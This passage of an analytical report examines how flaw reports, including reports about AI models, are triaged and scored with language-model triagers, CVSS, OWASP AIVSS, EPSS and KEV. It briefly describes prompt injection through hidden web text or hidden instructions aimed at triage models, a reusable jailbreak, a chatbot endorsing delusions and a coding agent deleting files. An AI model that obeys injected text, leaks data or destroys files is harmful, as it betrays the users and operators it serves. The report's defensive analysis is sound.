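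| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems. The scanner was good at finding bugs but bad at judging which ones mattered for security. The team had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more of the findings a year earlier.

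AI developers can expect a similar change. As invented reports disappear, more of the queue will be true reports of little consequence, such as a jailbreak that works every time but produces only what a search engine would. Analysts won't be able to rule these out by testing whether the behaviour reproduces, because it does.

### Language models as triagers

An obvious way to handle a flood of AI-written reports is to use AI to review them. *Narratives Mislead*, an October 2026 study, is a useful test of this approach because it used full bug bounty reports, including the reporters' accounts of the damage an attacker could do. The researchers collected 4,281 public reports from HackerOne and from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. They tested eight language models on 240 Huntr reports for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on a full CVSS rating. They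 tried prompts with and without a worked example, and with and without instructions to reason step by step.

The best combination of model and prompt chose the correct severity level for 49.58% of the 240 reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.17%. Further training on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

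Most of the errors were overestimates. Every prompting set-up overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and one did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports correctly.

The researchers examined four reports in depth and identified three causes:

- The models treated possible damage as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what the attacker might do next. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidential data as high, although the flaw disclosed no data.
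- They confused serious damage with damage that crosses a security boundary, which CVSS rates separately.
- They assumed the worst when information was missing.

The eight models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are old by late-2026 standards, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. In one, a website let users change their email address without entering a password. The model reasoned that an attacker could use this to take over an account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. A more capable model may be better at imagining how an attack could continue, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

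However, the model may not have been wrong. The NVD had scored that flaw 3.5 and Huntr 8.1, and the two disagreed on three of the four reports. Some of the apparent errors in the main test must therefore be reasonable disagreements. But this doesn't easily explain why the models gave such high scores, since the reporters who helped decide the official ratings had no reason to want low ones.

A much simpler system seems to do far better. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *VLAI*, trained a small language model on about 550,000 published vulnerability descriptions. It chose the right one of four severity levels for 82.8% of the descriptions set aside for testing. In a second trial, it rated new vulnerabilities before they had official scores, and about 85% of its ratings matched the level experts later assigned. The second result is more persuasive because the answers did not yet exist, although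 the paper doesn't report how many vulnerabilities the trial included.

The two studies are hard to compare because VLAI scores short descriptions that have usually been edited for publication. Editing may have removed the reporter's speculation, and the text often contains phrases such as "execute arbitrary code" that are associated with particular scores. VLAI also cannot detect whether a vulnerability exists. It would probably have rated the invented SQLite advisories as severe because they used the vocabulary of real ones. It could be useful for sorting a catalogue of accepted vulnerabilities but would be a poor choice for triaging incoming reports.

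*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could use the SSVC decision trees to recommend an action. It gave four models 384 known vulnerabilities, with 12 styles of prompt and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre). Only Gemini Flash 1.5 recommended the right action more than half the time. All four models recommended responses that were too urgent more often than responses that were too relaxed. The models are old, and three were cheap, small versions.

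Some overestimation may be acceptable in triage, since missing a serious flaw is usually worse than checking a trivial one. If a model added one point to every score, the order of the queue would hardly change. But the errors depend on how the report describes the damage, so a minor flaw described in alarming language can rank above a serious one described plainly.

Language models may be more useful for checking facts. According to the SQLite forum post, the Linux company SUSE ran many of the invented advisories through Claude, which flagged them as fabricated. This is only an anecdote, but the source code could settle whether each advisory was real. Stenberg also finds that AI-assisted reporters now often supply good demonstrations of the bug, which used to be one of the hardest parts of their work.

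### Paying by severity, and the safeguards

Many bounties pay more for severe flaws, so a reporter gains by writing that a flaw "could lead to" a complete takeover. This needn't be a lie, but a triage model that treats it as fact will raise the score. A reporter can also easily use an AI assistant to write 20 versions of a report, then submit the one that another model rates highest. A dishonest reporter could even hide instructions to the triage model in the text, a form of prompt injection.

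Ending payments would not solve this. Curl paid nothing for the findings from Anthropic's scanner, which still classified 40 of them as vulnerabilities when the curl team did not. Some people may also want a lower score. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that a vendor could leave out words such as "remote code execution" to make its flaw look less serious.

One safeguard is to separate evidence from claims before anyone scores the report. *Narratives Mislead* proposes fixed fields for this, including what the reporter observed, what the attacker gains and what remains unknown. The reporter's predictions go in a field of their own that does not count towards the score. The following version adapts the idea to AI flaws, using plausible entries for Report E:

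| Field | What belongs there | Report E |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version and access channel | Product named, version unknown |
| Source of the attack | The user, or an outsider using a web page or file | An outsider, according to the reporter |
| Observed effect | An output or action that logs or a recording can confirm | Nothing confirmed |
| Rate | Number of attempts and successes | Reporter gives none; developer has no successes |
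| Claimed consequences | The reporter's own words, not scored | Theft of customer data |
| Unknown | Facts that could change the decision | Whether the session took place; whether data left the system |

When the researchers rewrote the report about email addresses in their own format, Claude Opus 5.5 lowered its score from 6.1 to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, scored 2.4. Whoever fills in the fields can therefore still influence the score through wording. A paid reporter could exaggerate in the "observed effect" field, so an analyst or an automatic test should confirm that entry before it counts.

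The researchers also recommend having the model choose only the individual CVSS ratings and an ordinary program calculate the score from them, which prevents the arithmetic mistakes some of the models made. They would have a human review any high or critical rating based on speculation or incomplete information.

That rule would catch many exaggerated reports but not the serious ones that the model scored too low, because nobody would look at them again. Analysts should therefore also review a random sample of all reports, including those the model dismissed, without seeing its score first. If they check 300 randomly chosen dismissals and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the model's dismissals are wrong. The sample has to be random, because a reporter who knew which reports humans would read could write accordingly.

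For Report E, these safeguards would keep analysts from basing the time they spend on how alarming the story is. The analyst should first ask for the time, the account and the session identifier, and search the logs for them. That might take an hour, while trying to recreate the theft could take a week. If the logs show the session and data leaving the system, the developer has an incident and should respond at once, whether or not anyone can reproduce it. If complete logs show no such session, the analyst can close the report and explain why.

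A report is hardest to check when the reporter can't supply those details or the developer's logs no longer go back far enough. The analyst should then mark the report "unconfirmed" and leave the severity blank. The report stays searchable, and if a second person independently describes the same theft, the analyst reopens it.

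## The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and whether its scores are valid

Most published vulnerabilities carry a CVSS score from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003, and FIRST, an association of incident response teams, took it over in 2005. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are rated low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. Security teams use these ratings to decide what to patch first.

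CVSS is free, familiar and quick to apply, so an AI developer could use it to rank the flaw reports it receives. But researchers have argued for years about how valid the scores are, even for ordinary software.

### How version 3.1 calculates a score

In version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst rates a vulnerability by choosing one value for each of eight "base metrics". The values below and their numbers come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

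| Metric | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope is changed) |
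| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed; selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eight ratings together form a "vector". NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation that turns a vector into a score:

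```
Impact base = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact (scope unchanged) = 6.42 × Impact base
Impact (scope changed)   = 7.52 × (Impact base − 0.029)
                           − 3.25 × (Impact base − 0.02)^15

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score (scope unchanged) = Impact + Exploitability
Score (scope changed)   = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise the analyst caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. The term raised to the 15th power subtracts up to about 0.6 points when the impact is very high, and almost nothing otherwise.

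In Report A, hidden text on a web page makes a shop's support agent reveal another customer's order. Suppose the attacker opens a chat with the agent and asks it to read the page. The attack works over the internet and requires no special preparation, account or help from anyone else. It reveals one order, so the loss of confidentiality is low, and the damage stays within the shop's system.

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
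Impact base    = 1 − (1 − 0.22) × 1 × 1 = 0.22
Impact         = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
Score          = 3.887 + 1.412 = 5.299, rounded up to 5.3 (medium)
```

Another analyst could reasonably choose other values. If the attack works only when another customer gets the agent to read the page, user interaction is "required" and the score falls to 4.3. If the attacker can repeat the attack until they have every order, the loss of confidentiality is high. If the orders sit in a separate system with its own access rules, the scope is changed. With high confidentiality loss, changed scope and no user interaction, the score is 8.6.

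### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (November 2023) drops the scope metric and has analysts rate losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent systems" that the attack reaches. The ratings for subsequent systems can include effects on human safety.

Attack complexity now covers only the defences an attacker has to get around. A new metric, attack requirements, covers other conditions the attack needs, such as winning a race between two processes. User interaction has a third value, to distinguish a victim who only opens a page from one who clicks through a warning.

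Version 4.0 also has optional metrics. Threat metrics record whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, and environmental metrics record how much the affected system matters to a particular organisation. Supplemental metrics, including one for safety, add information without changing the score. FIRST wants people to use the label "CVSS-B" for a score that uses only the base metrics, and "CVSS-BTE" for one that also uses threat and environmental metrics.

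The method of calculation is completely different. The metrics allow about 15 million combinations, far too many for experts to rank, so the working group that maintains CVSS proceeded in stages, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes:

1. The group sorted the 15 million vectors into 270 sets of roughly equal severity.
2. Experts compared the sets and judged which were more severe.
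3. The group turned these judgements into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each comparison counts as a match, and the more severe set wins.
4. Five members of the group, which has more than 30, marked where they thought low should become medium, medium high and high critical. The group used the average of their choices.
5. Within each band, a clustering method gave sets with similar Elo ratings the same score.
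6. A small adjustment ensures that changing any one metric changes the score by at least 0.1.

The first stage applies simple sorting rules to six groups of metrics. CERT/CC calls these groups "equivalence sets" and says their results combine into a single code for looking up a score. A scoring program distributed by Debian Linux contains the rule for the first group. A vulnerability gets the most severe level if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without privileges and without user interaction. It gets the least severe level if it needs physical access or meets none of those three conditions, and the middle level otherwise.

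### Whether the numbers have any justification

The ratings in version 3.1 are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. "Low" confidentiality loss means some loss and "high" means total loss. Those definitions don't specify how much worse one is than the other, but the formula assigns each rating a number. If nothing else is lost and scope is unchanged, going from none to low adds 1.4 points to the impact part of the score, and going from low to high adds another 2.2.

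The specification doesn't explain these numbers, the multipliers or the 15th power. According to *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC and colleagues objected in 2018 that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified". *Time to Change the CVSS?*, a 2021 follow-up by Spring's group, also criticised CVSS for ignoring context and consequences for human life, for example when a flaw is in a medical device.

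The formula's constants have no published rationale, but Mell and colleagues describe how the formula was developed. Members of the CVSS working group assigned a set of real vulnerabilities to five severity levels, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each one in the right score range. No equation did this perfectly, so scores can be off by up to 0.5 points at the boundaries between ranges, according to the specification. The working group did not publish enough data for anyone to repeat the exercise.

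Mell and colleagues, including Spring, therefore ran their own test. They took the 66 vectors that accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD, and 12 experts from the working group compared them in pairs, choosing from "much less severe" to "much more severe". An algorithm merged the 12 sets of answers into one ranking by voting. The researchers then looked for the scoring system closest to CVSS that agreed completely with that ranking. The official scores differed from that system's scores by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

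This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions, so the odd-looking constants probably do little harm. But the test didn't compare the scores with the damage vulnerabilities cause. The experts also received finished vectors, whereas an analyst has to choose the vector, often from an incomplete description. As Report A shows, that choice can change a score by more than four points.

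Version 4.0 addresses part of the original complaint, because its ranking comes from comparisons, which suit ordinal data, and FIRST has published the method. But the scores still rest on expert opinion, and the band boundaries rest on the opinions of five people. The gaps between scores also don't measure harm. A larger gap in Elo ratings only means that an expert is more likely to call one set of vectors worse than the other.

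A precise score may also be of little use for ordering a long queue. If 66 vectors still covered 90% of the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August 2026, an average of about 146 vulnerabilities would have shared each vector and therefore had the same score.

### Raters who disagree with one another and with themselves

Wunder and colleagues tested whether people who use CVSS at work give the same vulnerability the same ratings. They first interviewed three experienced users and surveyed another 18, who complained especially about scope and about telling "network" from "adjacent network". In the main study, 196 users rated vulnerabilities from descriptions, normally four each from a pool of ten. They disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and scope, even for very common kinds of vulnerability such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code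 in a visitor's browser.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed a severity level. The ratings were probably more consistent than this sounds, because the figure appears to count anyone who changed at least one level. If each person had a one-in-four chance of changing each of four ratings independently, 68% would change at least one. The participants also volunteered for the second round, so they may not be typical. Still, a company has a serious problem with its queue if a quarter of its vulnerabilities get a different severity level when the same person scores them again.

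The errors had more to do with the metrics themselves than with participants' experience or familiarity with the official documents. Training, the usual remedy for inconsistent scoring, could still help in some places, since 30% of participants had never read the documentation. A typical assessment took about five minutes. About 85% of participants thought CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

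Earlier studies found similar problems. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study of version 2 by Holm and Afridi, in which the severity levels assigned by 384 participants differed from the NVD's in 38% of evaluations. In a 2020 study of version 3.0, Allodi and colleagues had 73 people score 30 vulnerabilities. Computer science students did worse than security students and professionals, but even the better groups' scores varied widely. The researchers left out the scope metric because even the designers of CVSS had trouble rating it.

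In the Inspector General's consistency test, the closest thing to a recent replication, pairs of specialists seldom chose identical ratings. Analysts may rate more consistently under version 4.0 because it replaces the scope metric, but they now also have to distinguish two kinds of user interaction.

Wunder and colleagues also had participants rate security weaknesses that are not quite vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals which software it runs. Participants rated these inconsistently too, and some questioned whether CVSS was suitable for them. The same doubt would apply to many reports about AI models.

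### "Severity, not risk"

Another criticism is that a high score poorly predicts which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci made the best-known case for this in 2014. They compared scores with evidence of real attacks and concluded that fixing a vulnerability only because it had a high score was no better than choosing at random. Even a perfect severity score would leave a security team with too much to do. If half of all vulnerabilities scored 7.0 or more, and that half included all of the 1.4% that attackers exploit, attackers would still exploit fewer than 3% of the high-scoring vulnerabilities.

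FIRST responds that the base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone to assess risk. It advises organisations to add threat and environmental metrics, then consider factors that CVSS leaves out, such as the number of customers affected, financial losses and threats to life.

The distinction between severity and risk partly answers Allodi and Massacci, because a flaw can be severe without attracting any attackers. But the base score also includes a judgement about likelihood. FIRST gives remote attacks a higher severity because it assumes that more people could carry them out. The distinction also doesn't make ratings more consistent, since two analysts who accept it can still disagree about how severe the same vulnerability is.

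Often only the base score is available, because vendors and public databases usually leave out the threat and environmental metrics, which depend on the user's own circumstances. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), only the base group had been in practical use before version 4.0, partly because working out the optional metrics takes time and resources. If one in twenty of August's disclosures affected a company, spending five minutes on the optional metrics for each would take almost 45 hours that month, and the company would have to repeat the threat ratings as attackers changed their behaviour.

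A company that leaves out threat or environmental values gets a pessimistic score, because CVSS version 4.0 treats each missing value as the worst case. FIRST presents the threat metrics as a way to lower base scores that many people consider too high.

Rules and contracts make the problem worse. The US government's FedRAMP programme requires NIST's score, which most new CVEs now lack. Suppose a contract gives a supplier 15 days to fix a critical vulnerability and 90 days to fix a high one. Raising the score from 8.9 to 9.0 then shortens the deadline by 75 days. *Narratives Mislead*, the study of severity scoring by language models, gives an example in which reading a single metric differently changes the score by as much as 1.4 points. FIRST can reasonably blame whoever wrote the contract, but the supplier is still bound by the deadline despite FIRST's warning.

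### An attempt to score a machine-learning flaw

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They tried CVSS on a real CERT/CC notice warning that someone can make image recognisers and other classifiers trained by gradient descent misclassify inputs. Neural networks are normally trained this way, so the notice applies to an enormous number of products.

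They scored a "reasonable worst case", as CVSS requires. An attacker could force a misclassification remotely and automatically, without an account or a user's help. The classifier might be part of a car or robot and affect its behaviour, so they set scope to changed. Misclassification is a loss of integrity, which they rated high. They also rated the loss of availability high, because the same flaw could make a self-driving car change lanes and crash. The score was 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality.

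Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, or at least "out of sync" with scores for other vulnerabilities. They couldn't tell whether the flaw was that severe or CVSS was the wrong way to score it, but they suspected CVSS was the problem because people had already complained about its scores for medical devices, robots and industrial control systems.

The car crash accounts for much of the score. Without it, and with the other ratings unchanged, the score would be 8.6. If the damage also stayed inside the classifier, it would be 7.5. An analyst can normally limit the worst case by looking at what a product does, but an algorithm could be part of almost anything. The same is true of a general-purpose language model, which might answer questions about shoes in one company's product and drug doses in another's. A developer that always assumed the worst use would give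 nearly every flaw a high score.

### Scoring Reports A to D

Under version 3.1, the invented reports get these scores:

| Report | Losses the analyst counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: support agent reveals an order | Some or total loss of confidentiality | 4.3 to 8.6, depending on three ratings |
| B: jailbreak helps with cyberattacks | None in the model | 0.0 |
| B, counting a later victim | Total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 10.0 |
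| C: chatbot endorses delusions | None | 0.0 |
| D: coding agent deletes files | Total loss of integrity and availability | 5.3 to 9.1, depending on an imaginary attacker |

Report A fits the scoring system reasonably well because it involves an attacker, a system with a security boundary and a leak of confidential data. Its scores vary widely, but only because analysts disagree about user interaction and scope, as they do with ordinary vulnerabilities. Agreed rules for scoring support agents could narrow the range. Prompt injections also fail some of the time. The attack requirements metric in version 4.0 might cover this, since its examples include attacks that may have to be repeated, but it has only two values.

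The jailbreak in Report B leaks no secrets from the model, corrupts no data and doesn't stop the service. Its impact is therefore zero, and so is its score. The harm falls on whoever the jailbreaker attacks next, who may have no connection with the model or its developer. Counting that victim's losses raises the score from 0.0 to 10.0. Version 4.0 allows for losses in subsequent systems, but FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. The jailbreak supplies advice, but to use it the attacker still needs a vulnerability in the victim's computer, which is scored separately.

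Attack complexity is also hard to rate for Report B. Version 4.0 rates it high when an attacker has to get around security measures and low when an attacker can expect repeatable success, and a reusable jailbreak meets both conditions. Several groups have responded by designing separate scales for jailbreaks.

Report C has no attacker. The person harmed is a user who is using the chatbot as intended. The four exploitability metrics have nothing to measure, and the formula gives zero whatever the analyst enters for them, because the model loses no confidentiality, integrity or availability. An analyst could call the chatbot's bad answer a loss of integrity, but then every wrong answer from a chatbot would be a vulnerability. Version 4.0 could record harm to the user, since subsequent systems can include human safety, but the analyst would still have to invent an attacker to complete the score.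 The most worrying thing about Report C is the number of people affected, which FIRST leaves outside CVSS.

Report D has no attacker either, but its impact is obvious because somebody's files are gone. If the analyst treats this as a total loss of integrity and availability and leaves scope unchanged, the impact subscore is 5.18. The rest of the score depends on the exploitability ratings, which can vary with the attacker the analyst imagines even though the coding agent is the same. If the attacker can act over the internet with no preparation, privileges or help, the score is 9.1. If they need physical access, preparation, administrator rights and somebody's help, it is 5.3.

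The failure rate in Report D doesn't affect the score. An agent that deleted files in 1 run out of 20 would get the same score as one that did so in 1 out of 20,000. Version 4.0 explicitly excludes the number of attempts from the attack complexity metric, where it might seem to belong.

Version 3.1 had an optional metric called report confidence, which recorded how sure people were that a vulnerability existed. Analysts could have used it to mark Report E as unconfirmed, but FIRST retired it in version 4.0, noting that the answer was usually "confirmed". It would have been one of the more useful parts of CVSS for a developer who receives unverified reports from the public.

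### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, has tried to extend CVSS to AI agents. It released version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that an ordinary vulnerability becomes more dangerous in a system that can plan, remember and use tools. For example, an agent with access to a leaky database might read the data and email it to a competitor.

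The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how far the agent can act without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how much natural language controls what it does
- how much it relies on information about its surroundings
- how variable its behaviour is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- whether it keeps memories
- whether it can take on different identities
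- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

OWASP combines them as follows:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS score + Uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 for a vulnerability under attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional, pending evidence from real use.

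In one worked example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score for this attack is 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. This brings the final score to 7.1 and moves the vulnerability from low to high severity.

The same thing happens throughout OWASP's ten worked examples:

| Band | Examples under CVSS 4.0 | Examples under AIVSS |
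|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

This makes the scores less useful for triage. OWASP advises users to compare bands and ignore small differences within them, but its ten examples fall into only two bands, and seven are critical. OWASP also says that the uplift can significantly change the order of vulnerabilities, but only one pair swaps places in the examples: an impersonation attack scores slightly higher than a cascading failure under CVSS, and lower under AIVSS. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate its ten core risks, so an ordinary queue would presumably contain milder cases. But even a CVSS score of 0 becomes 7.4 with the examples' average factor total of 7.65, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

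The formula has this effect because the uplift is largest when the original vulnerability is least serious. If the analyst gives Report C a base score of 0 and the chatbot's factors add up to 3, AIVSS gives 2.9. Any other flaw in that chatbot with the same base score and factor ratings would also get 2.9, including one that never hurts anybody. Most of the factors describe what the agent can do and reflect little of what the particular flaw does to people.

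AIVSS is also no better than CVSS at scoring a fault without an attacker. In another of OWASP's examples, which involves no attack, a programming mistake causes agents to keep incomplete logs. OWASP fills in the exploitability metrics by supposing that an ordinary user triggers the unlogged actions. The mistake scores 5.3 under CVSS and 8.3 under AIVSS. Scoring Report D would require a similar assumption, and its failure rate would still not affect the score. The factor for variable behaviour comes closest to measuring that rate, but it describes how unpredictable the agent is in general, and a highly unpredictable agent might delete files often or almost never.

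OWASP recognises that its scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them. But its formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference by the sum of ten rough ratings, and adds the result to the CVSS score. This makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful.

The factors are a useful checklist. When a flaw has a low CVSS score but a high AIVSS score, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's tools, memory or independence, because patching the flaw alone will not reduce the risk much. For Report A, that could mean letting the support agent look up only the current customer's orders. This restriction would also protect against injections that nobody has reported yet, and a developer could decide on it without calculating a score.

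## Estimating how likely a flaw is to be exploited

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities, and a high CVSS score is a poor predictor of which ones. Security teams therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which forecasts exploitation, and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Both depend on records of real attacks, which would be harder to assemble for flaws in AI models.

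### How EPSS produces a score

An EPSS score is a daily estimate of the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. Empirical Security generates the scores, according to its *EPSS Models*, and FIRST publishes them for free.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first version of the system, which used 16 facts about a vulnerability to predict exploitation within a year of disclosure and fitted in a spreadsheet. Practitioners found a year too long because they mostly have to decide what goes into the next round of patches, so version 2 shortened the window to 30 days. Version 5, released in June 2026, covers more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

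*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST does not share the model, its code or its data. The fullest public account, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), describes version 3.

The labels the model tries to predict come from records of attacks. Four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise) supplied data from intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the vulnerability.

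The researchers then described each CVE with 1,477 features:

- its vendor, type of weakness, CVSS ratings and common phrases in its description
- whether exploit code was public, and whether hacking tools included it
- how often people mentioned it on Twitter over the previous 7, 30 and 90 days
- how many references its record had, and whether it appeared on lists such as the KEV catalog
- how many days had passed since publication

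The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts CVEs by their features, and each new tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on a year of data ending in October 2022, then used it to score every CVE as it stood on 1 December. They compared the scores with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. In daily use, a CVE's score can rise as soon as someone publishes an exploit for it.

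A score of 0.10 means that among 100 CVEs with that score, about 10 should have at least one recorded exploitation attempt somewhere in the world in the next 30 days. The score doesn't measure how likely a particular company is to be attacked, or how likely an attack is to succeed.

In the December 2022 test, the predicted probabilities closely matched the observed rates. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. However, a low score is easier to get when exploitation is rare. Almost 8,000 of 192,035 CVEs had exploitation activity that month, so giving every CVE a probability of 4% would have scored about 0.04.

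### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Jacobs and colleagues compare rules for choosing what to fix using three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects.
- **Efficiency** is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.
- **Effort** is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects.

A security team that fixed every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more in December 2022 would have fixed about 110,000 CVEs and covered 82.1% of those that saw exploitation activity that month. Fixing every CVE with an EPSS score of at least 0.088 would have given almost the same coverage with just under 14,000 fixes. Either rule would have covered about 6,500 exploited CVEs, so the CVSS rule required, at best, about 17 fixes for each exploited CVE, and the EPSS rule required about two.

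The table adds three other rules from the same test. The efficiency figures in its first two rows follow from the numbers above.

| Fix every CVE that... | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a CVSS score of 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 6% at most |
| has an EPSS score of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
| has an EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| has an exploit in Metasploit, a hacking toolkit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
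| is in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

EPSS also does better for the same amount of work. When each rule selects about 28,000 CVEs, EPSS covers 90.4% of exploited CVEs and CVSS covers 33.5%.

The best threshold depends on how much a team can fix. Jacobs and colleagues cite research which found that the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month, while a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. A small team might prefer the 0.36 threshold, which wastes little work but misses almost a third of the exploited CVEs.

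The test probably overstates EPSS's performance a little, because the same network of sensors supplied both the training labels and the results. Coverage also gives every exploited CVE equal weight, whether an attacker could use it to read a list of usernames or to shut down a hospital. EPSS doesn't measure severity, so a team has to assess that separately.

### What gets a vulnerability into the KEV catalog

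CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that an attempt counts as exploitation even if the target was a honeypot. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does publishing a proof of concept, since that doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

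Evidence of exploitation does not have to be public. SecurityWeek found no public reports of malicious exploitation for some entries on the list, but CISA confirmed that attackers had used every vulnerability on it.

The catalog's coverage in the table is low partly because CISA includes only vulnerabilities relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure. Additions have also grown more slowly than CVEs. KBY Technologies counted 45% more additions in 2026, up to late November, than in 2025, while the number of CVEs doubled.

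A listing also doesn't show how urgent the problem is for a particular company. In August 2026, CISA added six vulnerabilities on one day, including one from 2015 and one from 2019. It gave federal agencies three days to fix two of them and two weeks to fix the other four, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, agencies must also consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit and what they would gain.

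### NIST's estimate of past exploitation

A vulnerability that is missing from the catalog may still have been exploited. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, propose a way to estimate that probability from old EPSS scores. Their metric, LEV, divides the time since a CVE's first score into 30-day windows and combines the scores from the start of each window:

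```
LEV = 1 − (1 − p1 × d1/30) × (1 − p2 × d2/30) × ... × (1 − pn × dn/30)

p = EPSS score on the first day of the window
d = length of the window in days (30, except perhaps the last)
```

Each bracket is the probability that a CVE escaped exploitation during that window. For a CVE that scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in three full windows, then 0.10 at the start of a 15-day window, the calculation is:

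```
LEV = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.35
```

Small probabilities can add up to a large one. A flaw in the WordPress plugin SupportCandy never scored above 0.16 in the 20 windows after its publication, but its LEV was 0.70.

Mell and Spring suggest ranking each CVE by the highest of its current EPSS score, its LEV and, if it is in a KEV list, a value of 1. LEV is not a substitute for a KEV list, because even when they selected every CVE with an LEV above 0.1, they found no more than 60% of the KEV catalog.

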